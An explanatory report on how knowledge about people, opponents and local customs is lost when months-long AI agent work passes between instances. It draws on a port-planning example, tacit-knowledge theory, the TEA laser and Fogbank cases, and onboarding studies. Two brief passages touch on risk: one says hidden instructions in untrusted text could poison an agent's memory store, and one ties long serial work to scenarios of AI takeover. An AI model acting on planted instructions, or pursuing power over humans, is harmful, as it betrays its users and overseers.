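# Context accumulation and tacit knowledge lost across AI agent handoffs

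## AI instances, handoffs and months-long campaigns

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, sending messages or running programs, and then reading the results. Agents can now finish work that would take a person a working day or more. AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, reproduces a chart from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the chart, the length of task Claude can manage rises from 4 minutes of human working time for Claude 3 Opus to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. Many undertakings, such as lawsuits and mergers, run for months, and each step depends on earlier steps and on how other people responded to them.

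A campaign is a goal-directed effort of that kind, with many dependent steps and other people involved. No agent today can keep months of such work in context at once, so the work has to pass through a series of instances. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own working context, and a session is the stretch of work it does before that context disappears. If the work is unfinished when a session ends, the instance (the predecessor) passes it to another (the successor) in a handoff.

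### Context windows and why sessions end

The context window is all the text a model can draw on while it produces a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used to train the model. The window is measured in tokens, which are fragments of about four characters in English. Current Claude models have windows of one million tokens, or roughly 700,000 words. An agent can fill that quickly, because its instructions, every message, every document it opens, every search result and its own reasoning count towards the total. All of this normally stays in the window from one turn to the next, so an agent that reads several long technical reports in the morning has much less room in the afternoon.

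Anthropic's system rejects a request that exceeds the context window and cuts off a response that runs out of space. Accuracy and recall decline before that point, as the window fills, which developers call context rot. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani doubts that any window now on the field's roadmap will hold a 24-hour run.

Sessions also end because a task is done, a program crashes, or a developer decides that a fresh start would work better. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described an example of such a fresh start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so the engineers cleared the context window from time to time and started a new agent with a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, and they went back to running a whole software build as one continuous session. Where a session ends is therefore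 partly the developers' choice, which they revise as models change.

A model's weights, the many billions of numbers that determine how it responds, are set in training and stay fixed while people use it. If an instance discovers that a certain official hates phone calls, that discovery exists only in the context window and is lost when the window is gone. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's description of the problem: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Downes (2026) points out in *What is agent memory?* that people, by contrast, never stop learning, so in a person "the model is the memory". A developer could in principle retrain a model on what its instances had seen, but Downes considers continual training impractical today because of the energy and computing power it requires.

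Fixed weights also have an advantage. A person who joins a project halfway through has a different education and different habits from the colleague who left. A successor instance has the same weights as its predecessor, and therefore the same general skill, provided nobody has switched models in between. It drafts as well and knows as much law, but it lacks situational knowledge, which is knowledge of the people, opponents, history and customs of this particular case.

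### Four channels to a successor

Situational knowledge can reach a successor through a note, compaction, external memory or the full record. Current products offer all of these, usually in combination.

A note is a short text that the predecessor writes for the successor, which reads it instead of everything the predecessor saw. In the arrangement that the engineer at Anthropic described, the note sets out the state of the work and the next steps. The new agent starts with an uncluttered context window, but the note must contain enough for it to carry on. For software projects, Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends a fixed routine. The first session creates a progress log and a checklist of features before other work starts. Every later session begins by reading them and ends by updating the log, and it may tick off a feature only after testing it end to end. Even with a good routine, choosing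 what to put in a note is hard because, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) observes, the agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

Compaction replaces the older part of a working context with a summary so that the session can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary on the company's servers when the developer requests it or when the conversation reaches a set length. The developer can keep the last few turns word for word, and can change the summary instructions if the standard ones drop something a later turn needs. OpenAI also runs compaction on its servers once a conversation passes a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, the result includes an encrypted item that carries forward the key state and reasoning in fewer tokens. The item is opaque, so it is hard for anyone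 outside OpenAI to check what information it kept.

Compaction affects a campaign much as a handoff does, though strictly it is not one, because the same session continues. Afterward, the agent knows about its earlier turns only what the summary contains, like a successor who has only a note about the earlier work. Anthropic excludes compaction from its definition of agent memory, which covers only what an agent stores in readable form and keeps between sessions. *Agent memory*, from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), calls the summary "a lossy boundary" and says that, as a precaution, the agent system OpenClaw can prompt its agent to save important information to files before compaction.

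Those files are a form of external memory, meaning files or databases outside the model that later sessions can read and edit. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude create, change, rename and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. Anthropic's system automatically tells Claude to check this directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context window "might be reset at any moment". Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps notes on commands, patterns and past mistakes, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them when a session opens. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar feature that lets Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, retain preferences, project conventions and known pitfalls. OpenAI advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in an AGENTS.md file or in documentation stored with the project's code, and to treat the memories as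 a supplement.

Storage space is hardly a constraint. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, which covers agents that run on the company's own service, limits each memory store to 2,000 files of about 25,000 tokens each. That comes to 50 million tokens, or fifty full context windows, and a session can have eight stores attached. An instance can read only a small part of this in a day, so a great deal depends on how well its predecessors organised the files. The same page warns that if an agent reads untrusted text, such as a web page or a stranger's letter, hidden instructions in that text could lead it to write false material into the store, which later sessions would then trust. This danger matters to any campaign with an opponent.

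The record is the full, uncompressed log of what the instances saw and did. It is the only channel in which nobody has had to choose what to keep, so an instance that doubts a note can check it against the record. But the record can become too long to read. If 99 instances each leave half a million tokens, it runs to about 50 million, and instance 100 has to search it, which requires some idea of what to look for. One remedy is to have the record reread between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called "dreaming", which goes through past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and tidies the memory files.

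Developers can also avoid some handoffs. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* suggests giving an important stream of work one "durable thread", where preferences, old decisions and unfinished work accumulate. Such a thread may cost more to run than a fresh, short one. It also has to fit in the same finite context window, so an agent that works in it for months still relies on a mix of summaries and stored text.

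### What reaches instance number 100

For knowledge gained during a months-long campaign to reach instance number 100, an earlier instance must have put it into one of the channels, and it must have survived any shortening since. Instance 100 must then come across it in time and be able to act on it roughly as well as the instance that learned it first-hand. The knowledge must also still be true.

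Losses can compound over a chain of 100 instances. Suppose each instance sees only its predecessor's note and writes a new one from it. If each handoff independently has a 99 per cent chance of preserving a given fact, a fact from day 1 reaches day 100 with probability 0.99^99, or about 37 per cent. At 95 per cent per handoff, the figure is 0.6 per cent. Real chains will be less regular, since a careful writer protects the important facts and an instance can sometimes rediscover a lost one. With external memory and the record, losses need not compound in this way, because instance 100 can open a file that instance 3 wrote without going through the 96 instances in between. However, that file may describe a situation that no longer exists.

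*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes long-horizon tasks from long-lived settings. A long-horizon task has a single objective and ends when the agent has settled it. A long-lived setting consists of the people, rules, decisions and procedures that outlast any one task and shape the next. In such a setting, stored context can go stale and a procedure can stop working, even if the agent completed every task correctly. A campaign has features of both, because it has one overall goal but agents pursue it through many smaller tasks among people who remember, change their minds and react.

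Some scenarios in which AI systems take power from humans require long serial work, where each step must wait for the outcome of the one before and extra copies cannot speed it up. Researchers on AI risk therefore have a particular reason to ask whether a long line of short-lived instances can do such work, or whether it needs one agent that is present throughout.

### A running example: the port expansion

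In an invented but ordinary case, a port company needs planning permission from the local authority to build a controversial new container quay. The company gives the work to AI instances for 180 working days, one instance per day, so instance 100 works on day 100. Each instance writes a note in the evening and can edit a shared directory of memory files. If an instance's context window fills during the day, compaction shortens its contents. The company saves every day's record, and any later instance may search it.

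By day 100, the case file contains the application, technical reports, formal objections and hearing dates. The AI instances working on the campaign have also learned a lot that doesn't belong in any official document, and it falls into three categories.

The first is relationships. The campaign deals with a case officer at the planning office, several councillors, the chair of a residents' association and the owner of a boatyard beside the proposed quay. Instance 100 would need to know:

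- what the campaign has promised each of them, and what they have offered in return
- who keeps their word, and who agrees to things merely to end a conversation
- which residents would accept the quay if the port limited night work, and which oppose any expansion at all
- whom a careless leaflet offended in the sixth week, and whether the apology repaired the damage
- how far each of these people trusts the campaign, and why

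Then there is the adversary, a legal team acting for the objectors. Here instance 100 would need a working picture of how these particular lawyers think and respond:

- which arguments they have pressed, which they have quietly dropped and which they seem to be saving for court
- whether they answer a concession with one of their own or treat it as an admission of weakness
- their habit of sending a long request for documents just before a deadline
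- which weaknesses in the application they have noticed, and which they appear to have missed
- what they have worked out about the campaign's own methods

The planning office, finally, has local conventions, ways of doing things that hold in this one office and that hardly anyone has written down:

- officers expect to see an informal draft before a formal submission, though no published rule mentions it
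- some of the published deadlines are firm, and others allow a week's grace to anyone who telephones first
- a junior clerk, and not the head of the department, decides in practice which items go before the committee each month
- "minor amendment" has a narrower meaning here than in the national guidance
- nobody raises a new issue in the last few days before a committee meeting

These items depend on one another. The lawyers' late requests do harm because the office dislikes new material just before a meeting, but the case officer might make an exception for an applicant who has never misled the office. To handle such a request well on day 100, an instance would have to know the lawyers' habit, the office's custom and how much the case officer trusts the applicant, and understand how the three interact.

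## What tacit knowledge is, and which kinds text can carry

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides action but that nobody has put into words, whether or not anyone could. The definition includes both cases because the main dispute in the field is about how much of this knowledge people could write down if they tried. An AI instance can tell its successor in one line that a junior clerk decides what goes before the committee. It would find it harder to explain how to word a refusal so that the case officer does not take offence, even if it does this well every day. Researchers have tried for decades to explain this difference.

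### Polanyi and Hayek

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi's best-known example, from an earlier book, is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to tip steers towards the side of the fall. For a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the turn must vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it does not help anyone to ride.

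Polanyi also argues that such things are hard to tell because people cannot rely on a detail to notice something else and observe the detail for itself at the same time. A person feeling the way with a stick, for example, attends to the ground at its tip and relies on the pressure in the palm without attending to it. Polanyi calls the pressure "subsidiary". If people switch their attention to such a detail, it loses its meaning, as when pianists start to watch their own fingers and stumble. On this view, experts who rely on cues in this way are likely to write down their conclusion and omit the cues, even if they aren't hiding anything.

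In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek based his argument against central planning on what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. The fact that a ship is half empty is easy to state, but an economy contains a vast number of such facts, spread among many people and soon out of date. A planning board would receive them as statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may determine the right decision. Hayek concluded that the people familiar with the circumstances should make the decisions.

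Most situational knowledge is the kind Hayek described, knowledge of particular circumstances. It includes what economists who study bank lending call soft information. A note for a successor has the same weakness as the statistics, because shortening an account drops particulars. Hayek's remedy was to leave decisions to the people most familiar with the circumstances. The port company can't do that either, because the instance most familiar with them ends every evening.

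### Collins's three kinds

Since the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins has studied how scientists pass on what they know. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he argues that "tacit" had come to cover three different kinds of knowledge: relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins writes that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping it secret, but often the expert does not realise what the newcomer needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences".

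Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle make it explicit, and that the obstacle is how human bodies and brains happen to work. On the Moon, a bicycle would topple slowly, so a rider might have time to follow written rules for staying upright.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and the rules of a language are the standard example. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, Taber (2013) explains that Collins compares the people in a society to the neurones in a brain and regards individuals as parasites on the society's knowledge. Riding a bicycle in traffic also draws on collective tacit knowledge, because the rider has to know how drivers in that town expect cyclists to behave. Collins holds that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as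 far as we can foresee", but allows that some genius may one day do it.

All three kinds feel the same to a newcomer, because people acquire each of them by spending time with someone who has it. Collins suspects that this is why nobody had distinguished them before. So when a study finds that a recruit learned something only by sitting beside an experienced colleague, the colleague might still have been able to write it down.

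### How much could people write down?

Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, argued that other economists used "tacit" too freely. They offered two other explanations for most of what economists called tacit. The first is that writing the knowledge down may take too much effort. People may first have to develop a vocabulary for it, and the work is worthwhile only if enough readers will use the text before it goes out of date. The second is that a group may share a codebook, meaning the definitions and background its members need to understand one another, and know it so well that they no longer consult it. For example, an outsider who hears two planning officers agree to "treat it as a minor" may think they are relying on knowledge that can't be written down, when both learned the definition from the same manual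 fifteen years ago.

This is a good objection, and Collins concedes much of it with his category of relational knowledge. He qualifies this by saying that people can make such knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time". Anyone can write down a given item once somebody has pointed it out, but to write down everything a reader might need, the author would have to know which of countless things the reader lacks.

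The qualification goes back to Collins (1974), who asks in *The TEA Set* what a pupil must know to use the algebraic symbol *x*. The symbol means the same in chalk as in print, and the same on any day, but a capital *X* may mean something different. *x* may also have different values in different equations while the mathematician uses it "in the same way" in each. As the list of rules grows, it looks more like a list of every past use of *x*, which is no guide to the next use. If that is right, a codebook always needs readers who already know how to read it. The computer scientist Peter Naur thought much the same about programs and their documentation. The economists can accept this and still be right about most practical cases, since real readers usually share a great deal of background with the writer.

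The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka was more hopeful. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), he and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued that firms innovate by converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge and back. Their main example is a home bread-making machine from the Japanese firm Matsushita, whose prototypes baked badly. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough while stretching it. The engineers added ribs inside the machine to imitate the movement, and the bread improved.

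Critics doubted that any tacit knowledge had been converted. Haridimos Tsoukas (2003) objected that Nonaka had misread Polanyi, for whom the tacit part of a skill is what a person relies on and cannot be turned into a set of statements. Stephen Gourlay (2006) found the evidence for the conversions largely anecdotal. Collins, who also analysed the master baker's work, agrees that machines can take over much of it, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, a standard set by the people who eat bread. In the Matsushita story, Tanaka most likely found one movement that could be described but had not been, which was well worth doing but much less than putting a baker's skill into words.

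### A three-way test

A handoff needs a different standard from the one that divides Collins from the economists. What matters is whether a successor who reads a text can then act about as well as the predecessor did. Collins counts balance as explicable in principle, but a perfect scientific account of it would still leave the reader on the ground. For practical purposes there are three possibilities:

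- **Someone could have written it down but did not.** The predecessor knew it, and would have said so if asked the right question. Better notes and more time to write them can fix this.
- **Nobody has yet worked it out.** This covers patterns that show up only over many cases, and habits that work for reasons nobody has identified. It is no use telling the predecessor to write more carefully. Someone has to investigate, and for that a full record may be worth more than any note.
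- **No text conveys it.** People may understand it well and describe it fully, and the reader still cannot do it. The successor needs practice or a demonstration, or else a machine that does the job instead.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) gives an earlier, more detailed list of five kinds of knowledge that one scientist can pick up from another through personal contact.

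| Collins's kind | What happens | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps back a trick of the trade, or the journal has no room for it | Someone could have written it down |
| Mismatched salience | The expert does not see what the newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer does not know what to ask | Someone could have written it down |
| Ostensive | Pointing, showing or touching gets across what words and pictures cannot | No text conveys it |
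| Unrecognised | The expert does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and a visitor copies the habit | Nobody has worked it out |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, as they form sentences in their native language | No text conveys it, at least for now |

The tacit knowledge a task requires can change over time. Collins expects scientists to recognise and explain much unrecognised knowledge as their field matures. Manufacturers can also build a difficult procedure into ready-made equipment, so the buyer no longer needs the skill.

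### The TEA laser

A TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas. The laser needs an electric discharge that spreads evenly, but at all but very low pressures the discharge tends to collapse into a narrow arc. Collins recounts how a Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 by using pulses too short for an arc to build up and running the discharge across the laser instead of along it. The design stayed secret until the laboratory announced it in 1970, when nobody else had got past about half an atmosphere.

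Other laboratories then set out to copy it. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The laser also suited a sociologist because it either worked or did not, so success was easy to recognise. Collins interviewed scientists at the laboratories about where they had got their information. None had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had also dealt directly with people whose laser already worked.

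In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the written sources lacked. The laser has a large capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, connected to its top electrode. Builders who had only the circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. The laser didn't work because the long lead had too much inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current. Builders who had visited another laboratory knew to make a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

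One sentence about keeping the lead short would have saved them the trouble. Any expert who understood the purpose of the frame could have written it, but a builder who had merely copied the frame from another laboratory could not. Collins at first compared the whole process to learning a language, but later decided that much of what the laser builders knew was relational, meaning that it could have been put into words. The case therefore supports the economists more than its fame as a classic example of tacit knowledge suggests. The sentence went unwritten because a line on a circuit diagram means only that two parts are connected, so an author who draws one has no reason to think about the length of the lead. A visitor to the laboratory, however, sees the frame without having to ask about it.

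Collins later studied the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which indicates how long a vibrating crystal keeps ringing. A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million, but for about 20 years nobody in the West got above 50 million. The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread or wire inside a vacuum chamber, makes it ring and times the decay. The skill is in hanging the crystal so that almost no energy leaks into the loop.

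In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow. Collins reports that neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow group were certain that the Russian figures were right because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. So they kept trying for three weeks, using 20 different suspensions with a crystal their visitor had left behind, but never measured more than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. In June 1999, with another crystal and another week of his help, they passed 100 million.

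The visits also passed on the belief that it could be done. A physicist who had struggled with a different laser told Collins, "Once you know it will go you can do it." A note can convey that belief in one line if the reader trusts the writer. The crystal example shows that an expert who is there in person can also be wrong, and that a written record may correct the mistake.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and found that it needed more Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the NNSA had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew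 how to make the material had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

NNSA knew this was one of the greatest risks to the programme. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. It then gave up on the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of a previous warhead programme had warned against that assumption. The new plant opened about a year late, and the agency moved money away from the pilot plant. In March 2007 it discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to get the programme back on schedule, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late.

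TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays the explanation from a journal of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the Fogbank they made was purer than the original. The material needed an impurity that the old purification method had happened to leave in, and the modern method removed too much of it. The original makers had never documented or controlled the impurity because they did not know it mattered. Once the new engineers identified it, they worked out the right concentration and added it deliberately.

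The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints a reply in which NNSA denies that it lost the recipe for Fogbank but concedes that the departure of experienced staff complicated the work. NNSA may have kept the recipe and still lost knowledge it needed, since a recipe can leave out a necessary ingredient. GAO also puts much of the blame on management, and notes that the plant's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly. Of the $69 million in extra costs, $22 million went on fixing production, and the rest paid for a substitute material and for keeping an idle assembly plant ready.

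Fogbank involved two of the three possibilities in the test. Its makers could have kept better records of their process. Staff at Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores of warheads, documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos still uses their records (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Interviews can capture what experts know but never recorded. Sandia National Laboratories' *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge* describes a project to collect what veteran weapons engineers had told their colleagues but never written down.

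No interview would have turned up the impurity, because nobody knew about it. Keeping the original staff might not have helped much either. In the old plant they would have gone on making good Fogbank without knowing why it was good, but in a new plant with better purification they would probably have run into the same trouble. Keeping the same staff protects a practice that nobody understands only as long as its surroundings stay the same.

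### When the successor is a copy of the same model

Unlike the people in these cases, a successor instance normally has the same weights as its predecessor. The consequences of this difference are inferred from how the models work, not from experiments.

Some of the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge goes away between AI agents, because a language model has no bodily skill to lose and the successor already has whatever its predecessor absorbed in training about language and manners. Collins would object to calling this knowledge, because machines do not share human social life. That objection matters less for a handoff, since both agents have the same gap.

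Copies also share the economists' codebook, so an instance that writes "minor amendment" can count on its successor to understand the phrase as it would. But an instance also builds up a local codebook as it works, which exists only in its context window. After a week of letters from the objectors' lawyers, a note that reads "handle the document request in the usual way" is clear to the instance that wrote it, but its successor has never seen how those requests are handled. Mismatched salience persists between copies because they have seen different things, and a writer that knows how similar its reader is may be slower to suspect a gap.

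Everything an instance has learned about the case is in its context window, so a successor that loaded exactly the same contents would know exactly as much, apart from some randomness in how models choose their words. People cannot transfer knowledge this completely, and no amount of reading would give a young engineer everything a retired one knows. Within a single session, then, an instance should learn almost nothing that text cannot convey, as long as the record is complete. A complete record would include any images and sounds, as well as the model's own reasoning, which developers do not always keep.

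By day 100, however, the port campaign's record is far too long to load whole, so someone has to select from it. A judgement that rests on faint cues in two hundred letters may have no adequate summary much shorter than the letters. For AI instances, the third possibility in the test therefore becomes a practical one, that no text short enough to read conveys the knowledge.

The constraints on writing things down also change. An instance can write a 5,000-word note at the end of its day for very little money, so the main constraint is the space the note takes up in the reader's context window. If instance 100 received such a note from each of its 99 predecessors, the notes would fill about 70 per cent of its window before it opened any new letters.

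Sharing its predecessor's weights does not help an instance notice what nobody has worked out, and may make it harder. A newcomer with a different background sometimes asks why people do something a certain way, while a copy is likely to share its predecessor's blind spots. Suppose the port campaign's first letter to the planning office happened to include a one-page map, and later instances kept including one. The replies come quickly because the case officer passes each letter to a colleague who looks only at the maps, but no instance knows this. Instance 60 decides the letters are too long and drops the map, much as the engineers cleaned up Fogbank, and the replies slow down. The evening notes never mention maps. The record contains every letter and the date of every reply, so a later instance could find the cause, but only if it thought to compare the letters from before and after the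 replies slowed.

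## Local conventions and what newcomers have to learn

Local conventions are the mostly unwritten habits of one organisation or project. They differ from general skills, which a worker can use elsewhere, and from written policy, which a newcomer can read on the first day. For example, someone who knows how to draft a planning application and has read the planning office's published timetable still would not know that the office allows a week's grace on some dates to anyone who telephones first.

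Intelligence is only of limited help in working out local conventions. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, when a different one would have served them about as well. Which side of the road a country drives on is an example. Even a brilliant visitor can't deduce it from first principles and has to watch the traffic. Many office habits are less arbitrary, but the reason for them may be an old quarrel or staff shortage that newcomers haven't heard of.

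Each successor instance starts as a newcomer. Research on new employees gives some idea of what local knowledge is worth, but it rarely separates conventions from the other things newcomers learn, such as who their colleagues are and how the firm's products work.

### How long newcomers take

Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus (2010), in *Developer Fluency*, used the records of four software projects to track how many tasks developers completed per month after they joined. The number levelled off within a few months in three small and medium projects, but took up to twelve months in a large one. Later tasks were harder, and once Zhou and Mockus adjusted for difficulty, productivity kept rising for all three years they measured. Developers also moved steadily towards work that mattered more to customers, to the rest of the system, to the team and to the project's future. Some of this must be growth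 in general skill, and managers may give important work to people they have come to trust. Still, the port campaign's 180 working days come to little more than eight months, which is shorter than the year it could take developers to level off in the large project.

Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 developers who had recently joined a team at Microsoft and 15 managers who had recently taken on a new developer for *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*. One manager expected a new developer to learn the tools and source code in the first week, design something after three or four months, and work independently after six. Eleven of the 32 developers had moved from another Microsoft team. They already knew the company but still had to learn the new team's code, customers, procedures and division of responsibilities.

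These developers usually looked in the documentation first and asked a colleague when it had no answer. Ju and colleagues also surveyed 189 other developers, of whom 90 per cent agreed that clear and complete documentation helps newcomers learn, and 98 per cent agreed that it helps newcomers to have a team where they can ask questions freely.

How well documents help newcomers seems to depend on the subject. Buchan, MacDonell and Yang (2019), in *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development*, asked eleven developers and testers in Auckland what had helped them settle into a new team, and had them rate how much each thing contributed to each of eleven goals. Internal documents scored high for learning to code and test as the team expected, but not for understanding the team's norms or the company's culture. Help from colleagues and team leaders scored highest for understanding the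 team's norms. Eleven people's impressions are thin evidence, and they concern only the documents these firms had, some of which were out of date or wrong. The ratings therefore don't show that norms are impossible to write down, since a firm that documented its coding standards but not its norms would get the same ratings.

Evidence from other occupations is similar. *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, 2007) is a meta-analysis of 70 studies, and *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 183 samples. Both looked at whether newcomers understood their role, had mastered their tasks and felt accepted by colleagues. In the 2025 analysis, job performance correlated at 0.38 with task mastery, 0.35 with acceptance and 0.23 with understanding the role (0 means no relationship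 and 1 a perfect one). In the 2007 analysis, the correlation between performance and acceptance was only 0.21.

Years of previous full-time work had little or no relationship with how well newcomers adjusted, so general experience does not seem to replace local learning. Newcomers' task mastery correlated at 0.29 with an approach in which experienced staff acted as role models and the firm welcomed newcomers as they were, but at only 0.10 with training them in groups away from the job. These correlations don't show that the approach improved mastery, because a newcomer who does well is also easier to accept. Only 40 per cent of the studies had data from anyone besides the newcomers.

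### The same surgeon at two hospitals

Most newcomers gain general experience and local knowledge at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, avoided this problem by studying heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals within the same few months. A surgeon has the same skill and training at each hospital but works with different nurses, anaesthetists, technicians and equipment.

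Huckman and Pisano used the records of every coronary bypass in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30 per cent of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. Huckman and Pisano estimated how a patient's chance of dying in hospital depended on the number of bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counting those at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere. They adjusted for how ill the patient was before the operation.

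An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's operations at the same hospital was associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death, nearly a fifth of the average predicted risk of 1.8 per cent. A similar increase in operations at other hospitals was associated with a fall of 0.01 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern held after adjusting for the past results of the surgeon and the hospital. By the study's estimate, if every surgeon had operated only at his or her main hospital, about 12 fewer patients a year would have died across the state, out of 598.

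Familiarity could explain the benefit of local experience, since surgical teams that know each other well can work with very little talk. Influence could also explain it, because a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may be able to insist on the best nurses. To test the influence explanation, Huckman and Pisano added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to the analysis. Local experience still seemed to matter, but the difference between local and outside experience was no longer statistically clear. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006), therefore describes the evidence for familiarity as preliminary.

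Even if familiarity is the whole explanation, some of it may be the nurses' familiarity with the surgeon, because they learn what this surgeon will ask for next. A handbook for visiting surgeons could describe the hospital's equipment and routines, but it would not teach the nurses anything about the visitor.

### Contractors and maintainers

Software allows a more direct comparison, because an outsider and an insider can do exactly the same job. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison while checking its measure of AI ability against real work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) took a handful of recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories, which are shared stores of a project's code, documents and history. They recorded how long the maintainers, the employees who look after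 the code, took to resolve each issue. Then they gave the same issues to outside contractors, drawn from a pool of skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average.

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. On three issues, a maintainer needed 5 minutes each, while the contractor needed 69, 81 and 93. On a fourth, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. There are only these four comparisons, and one used a slightly different version of the task.

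The multiple probably overstates the value of local knowledge on larger jobs. The contractors needed a similar amount of extra time on every issue, between 64 and 93 minutes, though Kwa and colleagues had no contractor's time for the longest issue, which took a maintainer almost four hours. This looks like a fixed amount of time spent learning an unfamiliar project, which would be a small part of a task lasting several days. Some of the delay also came from gaps in general knowledge, as when a contractor had to find out what a standard statistical method was. But the fixed extra time matters a great deal in a campaign that changes workers every day, because each new instance may have to spend it again.

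The maintainers also graded the finished work more consistently than contractors did. Two maintainers' scores for the same solutions correlated at 88 to 91 per cent, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for contractors. The standard for acceptable work was apparently also partly a local convention.

Kwa and colleagues gave the same issues to three AI models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Unlike the contractors, the models knew the standard tools and techniques, but they had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. One issue was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in less than five minutes, but the models failed in all of about 30 attempts. Current models are far stronger, so these failures are little guide to how they would perform. The human comparison is less dated, since a contractor today would know no more about METR's unwritten habits.

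METR's other 2025 experiment studied insiders. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

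METR judged that five features of the setting had probably contributed to the 19 per cent slowdown. One was that the developers relied on unwritten knowledge of the repository, which the AI tools could not use. Another was that they knew the code well, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew most about. This fits the view that unwritten local knowledge held the tools back. But the projects were also unusually large, and the developers often had to correct or discard the tools' code, so the trial can't show how much of the slowdown came from missing knowledge.

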